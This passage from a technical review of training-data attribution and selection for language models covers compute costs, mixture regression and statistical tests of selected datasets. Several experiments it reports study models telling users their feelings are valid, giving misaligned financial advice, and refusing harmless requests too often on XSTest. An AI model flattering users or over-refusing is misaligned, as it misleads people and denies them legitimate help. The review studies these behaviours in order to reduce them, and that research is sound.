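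Their experiments also show two cases where gradient scoring can justify its compute. In the first, a small model scores data for a much larger one. LESS became competitive when a 7-billion-parameter model scored data for a 70-billion-parameter model, and Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about ten times as large as the scoring model. That ratio is approximate because they tested only three sizes of Llama-2. In the second, the candidates' gradients are reused, which works for any number of targets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best alternatives when ten tasks shared the gradient computation and beat them when twenty did.

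An even smaller scoring model may be enough. Nayak and colleagues chose training data for Llama-2-7B using two SmolLM models with 135 million parameters, a fiftieth of its size. Their selections matched or beat random ones on all five tasks, and some beat Llama-2-7B's own. In the example above, scoring would then take as much compute as 12,000 training passes instead of 600,000. But Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, often did no better than random selection, and it remains unclear how to tell a good scoring model from a bad one in advance.

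Extra computation doesn't always produce a better model, which weakens the argument about compute. Yin and Rush assume that every method reaches the same performance once it has trained on the whole pool. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, however, training on the small share of the pool that LESS chose often gave better results than training on all of it. A developer in that position cannot replace selection with more training on the same pool, but could still give the baseline an equal amount of compute by trying several random samples or a less computationally demanding filter.

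Ivison and colleagues found that the extra computation for RDS+ was worthwhile when they selected at least about 326,000 examples. Their formula counts two forward passes over the pool, but one seems to be enough, so the actual threshold may be lower.

### Choosing a mixture instead of documents

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, chooses its pretraining data without scoring each document's influence. The team began with 152 datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and about 25 trillion tokens. After removing duplicates and benchmark answers, they used an embedding model to assign each document to one of 40 topics and a classifier to assign it to one of five quality bands, which gave 200 buckets. They then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets and fitted a regression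 that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. They use the regression to guide how often the large model sees each bucket.

This is close to the original datamodel, with buckets instead of single examples. A thousand training runs are enough to fit 200 weights to real training results, but not a weight for each of billions of documents, so DsDm had to estimate its coefficients from gradients. The Marin team avoids the errors in those estimates, though its results still have to carry over from small models to a large one. Computing a gradient for every document would take as much computation as training the scoring model on all 25 trillion tokens.

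The disadvantage is that the regression treats all documents in a bucket alike. Suppose a bucket holds medical forum pages of middling quality. Half give sound advice and would raise a benchmark score by 2 points, and half give confident but wrong advice and would lower it by 2. The regression would estimate that the bucket has no effect, and no sampling weight can separate the two halves. Signals that take less compute than attribution may fail too, because the pages share their vocabulary, topic and style, and are equally predictable. An attribution score could separate them if gradient steps on the sound pages, but not on the others, lower the query loss.

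Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is worth the compute in such cases, where opposing effects cancel within a coarse category. They add that the developer should not stop at a ranking, which is useful only for the run it was computed for. If attribution on a sample of the forum pages showed what the harmful ones have in common, the developer could train a small classifier to recognise it, split the bucket in two and let the next regression weight each part separately. The classifier would also work on new data without further gradient computations, so the compute spent on attribution would benefit many runs.

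The closest evidence comes from Coalson and colleagues, who reduced toxicity far more by scoring individual tokens than by deleting the documents with the highest attribution scores. Harmful and useful text were mixed within single documents, so a document's total score did not distinguish them. Matlin and colleagues point out that this experiment doesn't show whether a token classifier that needs little compute would have done as well, once the compute used for attribution is counted. They therefore propose judging attribution at equal total compute. Such a classifier is the right comparison because it could separate the same text without computing gradients.

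## How to test a selected dataset and detect bias from the score

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to steer pretraining. They want developers to work out what the high-scoring documents have in common, turn that property into a rule for choosing data, and test the rule on new text, rather than train on whatever scores highest. To guide these tests, they separate five questions that each need their own evidence.

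| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated target and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that people notice |
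| Does the relationship predict new results? | Predictions checked on data that played no part in making them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| Does the change to the data help? | A controlled comparison, including off-target effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the rule works elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account linking data, activations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

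Developers can answer the questions in any order, and a change to the data can help even if the reason for trying it was wrong. Success in one setting also doesn't show that a method will work in others. For example, IF-Guide reduced toxicity, but only in models trained on the text its scores came from.

Matlin and colleagues also say their position would be refuted if rules derived from attribution did not beat simpler filters, such as classifiers or perplexity, on new text at equal total computation. In the experiment they sketch, the developer computes attribution scores on 10 billion tokens, finds a property of the high-scoring text and trains a classifier to recognise it. The developer then uses the classifier to pick 10 billion tokens from a separate pool of 20 billion, and trains a model with 1 billion parameters on them. Models trained on text chosen by rival filters may receive extra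 training, using as much computation as attribution required. The rule passes if it beats the best rival on unseen tasks at the 5% significance level, without lowering accuracy on other tests by more than about 0.5 points. Failure on two different target skills would refute the position at that scale.

### Training on random sets of the same size

The most direct test is to train one model on the selected data and others on random sets of the same size, with the same starting point and number of steps. When the scores are used to remove data, the equivalent test is to compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random. These comparisons show whether the scores do better than chance.

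An experiment in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* shows why the random runs matter. A language model rated 25,000 fine-tuning examples for how much they encouraged presenting both sides of an issue, and the researchers removed more and more of the top-rated ones. The behaviour declined, but it declined just as much when they removed random examples, so the decline was no evidence that the ratings had worked. Removing the top-scoring 10% of examples also failed to stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, although fewer than 0.2% of examples contained such wording. This behaviour also appeared, though less strongly, in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly draws out behaviour the model already has.

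A random set usually differs from the selected one in length, source and answer format as well as in score, so the selected set could outperform it entirely because its answers are shorter. Comparing the selected set with random examples that have the same mix of lengths, sources and formats is a stricter test, because any remaining advantage must come from something else in the scores.

Retraining can also show that scores contain information that selection does not use. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four open language models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with influence functions and took the top and bottom 2.5%. They doubled the weight of these examples, deleted them or rewrote their answers, and retrained with the data in a fixed order. For comparison, they did the same to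 random examples.

Doubling and deleting examples had weak, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did no better. Rewriting the answers moved the behaviour in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did. The table shows a second experiment, which targeted refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. Higher is better on all three tests. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

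| Change to the examples | Examples chosen by | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Weight doubled | Highest scores | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Deleted | Highest scores | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Highest scores | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
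| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Highest scores | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

On the two tests of harmful requests, doubling the top-scored examples did not strengthen refusal, and deleting them did not weaken it more than deleting random ones. The scores therefore failed to predict the effect of reweighting, which is a problem for selection because it works by changing weights, mostly to zero. The scores were better at finding examples worth rewriting, although on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's distillation experiments, replacing answers removed a trait but deleting the prompts did not.

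### How large a difference has to be

Many of the gains reported for selection methods are about 2 points, and a single pair of training runs usually cannot establish a gain of that size. Suppose two models each answer about 60% of 920 questions correctly, 920 being the number of BBH questions in the metagradient experiment. Each accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{920}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}$$

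If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times that of each score, or 2.3 points, and a 95% margin of about 4.5 points. The developer would need about 4,600 questions to reduce the margin to 2 points.

A paired comparison is more precise. Both models normally answer the same questions, so only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose the new model gets 78 questions right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 60. The net gain of 18 questions is 2 points. Pairing reduces the margin from 4.5 points to 2.5, but the gain is still smaller than the margin and could be chance.

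These margins cover only the choice of questions, but retraining with another seed also changes the result. If runs on the same kind of data vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per method leave a margin of about 2.3 points from seed variation alone, and five runs leave about 1.5. Matlin and colleagues propose at least three runs, with confidence intervals from resampling the test questions. Those intervals do not capture the variation between runs. An experiment with three runs per method would often miss a real gain of 1 point, so failing to find a gain would be weak evidence against their position.

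Their limit of 0.5 points on off-target losses is even harder to check. ARC-Challenge, one of the tests they suggest for this, has 1,172 questions. If two models disagree on a tenth of them, the margin of error on the paired difference is about 1.8 points, so the developer could not tell a harmless change from a loss three times the limit.

### Predicting the effects of random subsets

Another test is the linear datamodeling score, which checks whether summed attribution scores predict the results of retraining on random subsets. A low correlation between the predicted and actual results indicates estimator error, or that the effects of individual examples are not additive. A careful version of the test takes many training runs. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on attribution in reinforcement learning, used 100 subsets of 4,096 examples and retrained 32 times without each subset, for a total of 3,200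 runs.

A high correlation is weak evidence about the extreme set that a developer would select. Suppose a developer plans to train on the 500 highest-scoring examples out of 10,000, and the test uses random halves of the pool. Each half contains about 250 of the top 500, and nearly always between 228 and 272. The test never trains on the top examples alone, so the correlation can be high even if those 500 have high scores because of large errors.

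The developer can cover this gap by testing the top of the ranking directly, for example by training on successive bands of it, as Nayak and colleagues did in their *Critical Look*. In a tail-patch test, which needs less computation, the developer trains the finished model a little further on the top-scoring examples for a query and measures how its output on that query changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that random examples had the smallest effect in this test, and checks the test against full retraining. That check is needed because brief extra training can give different results from full retraining, as the comparisons of influence functions with retraining showed.

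### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

Pretraining a large model again for every suspect group of documents would take too much compute. A developer can instead train the finished model to forget a chosen group, which is called unlearning, and then measure which abilities get worse.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used unlearning to check attribution scores for OLMo3-7B. They scored 5.7 million pretraining documents against four benchmarks and sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats. For each topic, they made the model forget the highest-scoring documents in one run and random documents from the same topic in another. This controls for topic, which a plain random set would not. The table gives the median extra accuracy lost by forgetting the high-scoring documents rather than the random ones, over 72 pairs of runs,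 as reported in the published version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*.

| Benchmark | Extra loss, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed on one of the four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. The first version of the paper concludes that targeted forgetting "usually" does more damage, which is stronger than these results support.

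The study also shows how hard it is to explain a high score. The category that most supported social reasoning was literature in the format of customer support. Its documents average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue. The dialogue or the short length might explain the score, or the classifier may have put unusual pages in this unlikely category. The unlearning result for SocialIQA doesn't show which explanation is right.

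Unlearning also has its own weakness, because a model may stop producing something without losing what it learnt. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends using new tasks to test the abilities that the forgotten data should have produced, and comparing the results with those of a model that never saw the data. Matlin and colleagues accept in their later paper that unlearning can only screen candidates. Suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and forgetting can damage neighbouring knowledge. If forgetting a document harms the model, that does not show that more text of the same kind would help.

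### Planted examples and known sources

The tests so far measure effects, but the developer does not know which examples should score high. Planting examples provides that knowledge. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes a model on invented facts and adds distractors, which share words with the questions but do not answer them. A method that ranks the distractors above the real sources is matching words. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, instead corrupted part of the training data, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained with ten seeds. They propose replacing retraining with a count of how much of the planted noise a method finds.

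The data-filtering study suggests that the count is not enough. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, had each method remove 6,000 examples, and then retrained.

| Removal by | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
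| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The influence function found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method, but removing the examples it selected left twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, its result is not clearly different from that of random removal. The effect of removal seems to depend on which bad examples a method finds as well as how many.

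Planted tests can also be too easy. The judge found nearly every planted bad example here, but it mostly did no better than chance on the ordinary behaviours in the same study, such as validating feelings. Planted harm comes from one recognisable source, whereas a natural habit may come from the whole dataset. Knowing where an example came from does not reveal its effect either. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data trained on synthetic tasks. It records how each task was generated and retrains without some of them. It finds that three properties of a score are related but distinct: how well it matches the known source, how well it matches the effect of retraining, and how stable it is.

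Sindlinger and colleagues used natural text to combine known sources with retraining. They chose a property, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because those answers plausibly depended on the removed sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item had the property.

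In the largest model, the best attribution method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about 50% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexives like "himself". For facts, it reached 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and tied with the best method on one other pattern, but did worse on the rest. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest attribution method. For two of the patterns, including reflexives, the scores were useful only after the researchers subtracted the score for an incorrect version of the sentence, so a developer without such contrasting pairs would get worse results.

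A high-scoring sentence without the property is not always a mistake. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but might score highly for reflexives because it also teaches agreement. Sindlinger and colleagues describe related work by William Dai and colleagues (2026), in which removing the most influential sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Facts are harder to judge. Removing all the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy on them by less than 4 points, so the removed text was not the only source. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed and small models, and they did not train on the highest-scoring sentences. Their results support using attribution to find relevant text, but do not show whether that text makes a good training set.

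### Rewording the query and changing the method

Two tests that need less compute check whether the selection depends on arbitrary choices. The first rewords the query set, scores the pool again and compares the two selections. If they differ greatly, the selection depends on phrasing, a problem CIGA was designed to reduce. The test cannot detect a bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for one answer format. A changed selection may also be harmless, so the developer should train a model on each selection.

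The second test is to score the pool with another attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods drew on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds.

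Attribution methods that rank documents differently may produce equally good models because they find different sets of useful examples. Schoenegger and Roth suggest instead that such methods work equally well for selection because they agree on which of two documents matters more, but agreement on pairs is nearly the same thing as agreement on the ranking. Two methods with a Kendall correlation of $\tau$ put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order, so even a weak correlation of 0.3 means 65% agreement. If the scores are normally distributed, two methods with that correlation would share only about 22% of their top 5%.

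Agreement between attribution methods is most informative when the methods use different information. Two gradient methods may both give high scores to short answers for the same reason, and their agreement would then hide the bias. Disagreement shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method is wrong.

### Results outside the query set

The developer should test the skill in formats that the query set did not use, to find out whether selection improved the skill itself or only the model's handling of one format. If the queries were multiple-choice questions, the test could require written answers. Matlin and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing data with GSM8K and testing on problems from a different mathematics collection. A poor result can mean either that the model did not learn the skill or that it has not practised the new format. Giving the same test to a model trained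 on random data helps to separate these two explanations.

Off-target tests measure losses outside the target, such as in general knowledge, fluency or safety. The developer should decide before training which losses are acceptable, so that a good result on the target does not influence the decision. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the top-scoring answers as refusals improved the response to harmful requests but halved the XSTest score, which they interpret as the model refusing too many harmless requests. The score on another set of harmless prompts rose from 0.64 to 0.76, so one off-target test would not have been enough.

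An average can also hide a loss within the target. If accuracy rises by 3 points on the nine tenths of questions in English and falls by 7 on the tenth in Bengali, the average still rises by 2. Reporting results by language, subject and answer length would reveal this, but small groups need many more questions. With 92 Bengali questions out of 920, the unpaired margin is about 14 points, so even a 7-point loss could be chance. The developer will also miss losses in groups that nobody thought to separate.

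The method used to grade the results should be independent of the method used to choose the data. If one classifier does both, examples it mislabels as harmless stay in the training set, and the resulting behaviour passes the test. When Coalson and colleagues graded IF-Guide with a second classifier, the measured benefit was much smaller. Two classifiers trained on similar labels may still make the same mistakes, so people should also grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model produced them.

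### Reusing one test set

All these tests lose value if the developer keeps using their results to choose the next selector. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good selection methods and reports the best score on the 920 questions. If the scores had independent standard errors of 1.6 points, the winner would look about 3 points better than it is. The models share some of that error because they answer the same questions. If any two disagree on 15% of the questions, the winner's apparent advantage is about 1.7 points, which is close to the size of many published gains. DATE-LM reports each method at its best temperature in its pretraining results, which inflates scores in the same way, but less.

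The damage grows when the developer builds each attempt on earlier results. Suppose 101 models answer 920 yes-or-no questions by guessing. The developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then takes the majority vote of all 101 on each question. The vote will score about 60% on these questions and 50% on new ones. A developer who keeps every selector change that happens to raise the test score inflates it in the same way, but more slowly.

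*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed how to reuse a test set more times before its results become unreliable. Developers see a test result only if it differs clearly from the result on the development data, and the test result they see has random noise added. A simpler precaution is to keep three sets of questions: one for computing the scores, one for choosing the selector and its settings, and one that stays unused until those choices are final.
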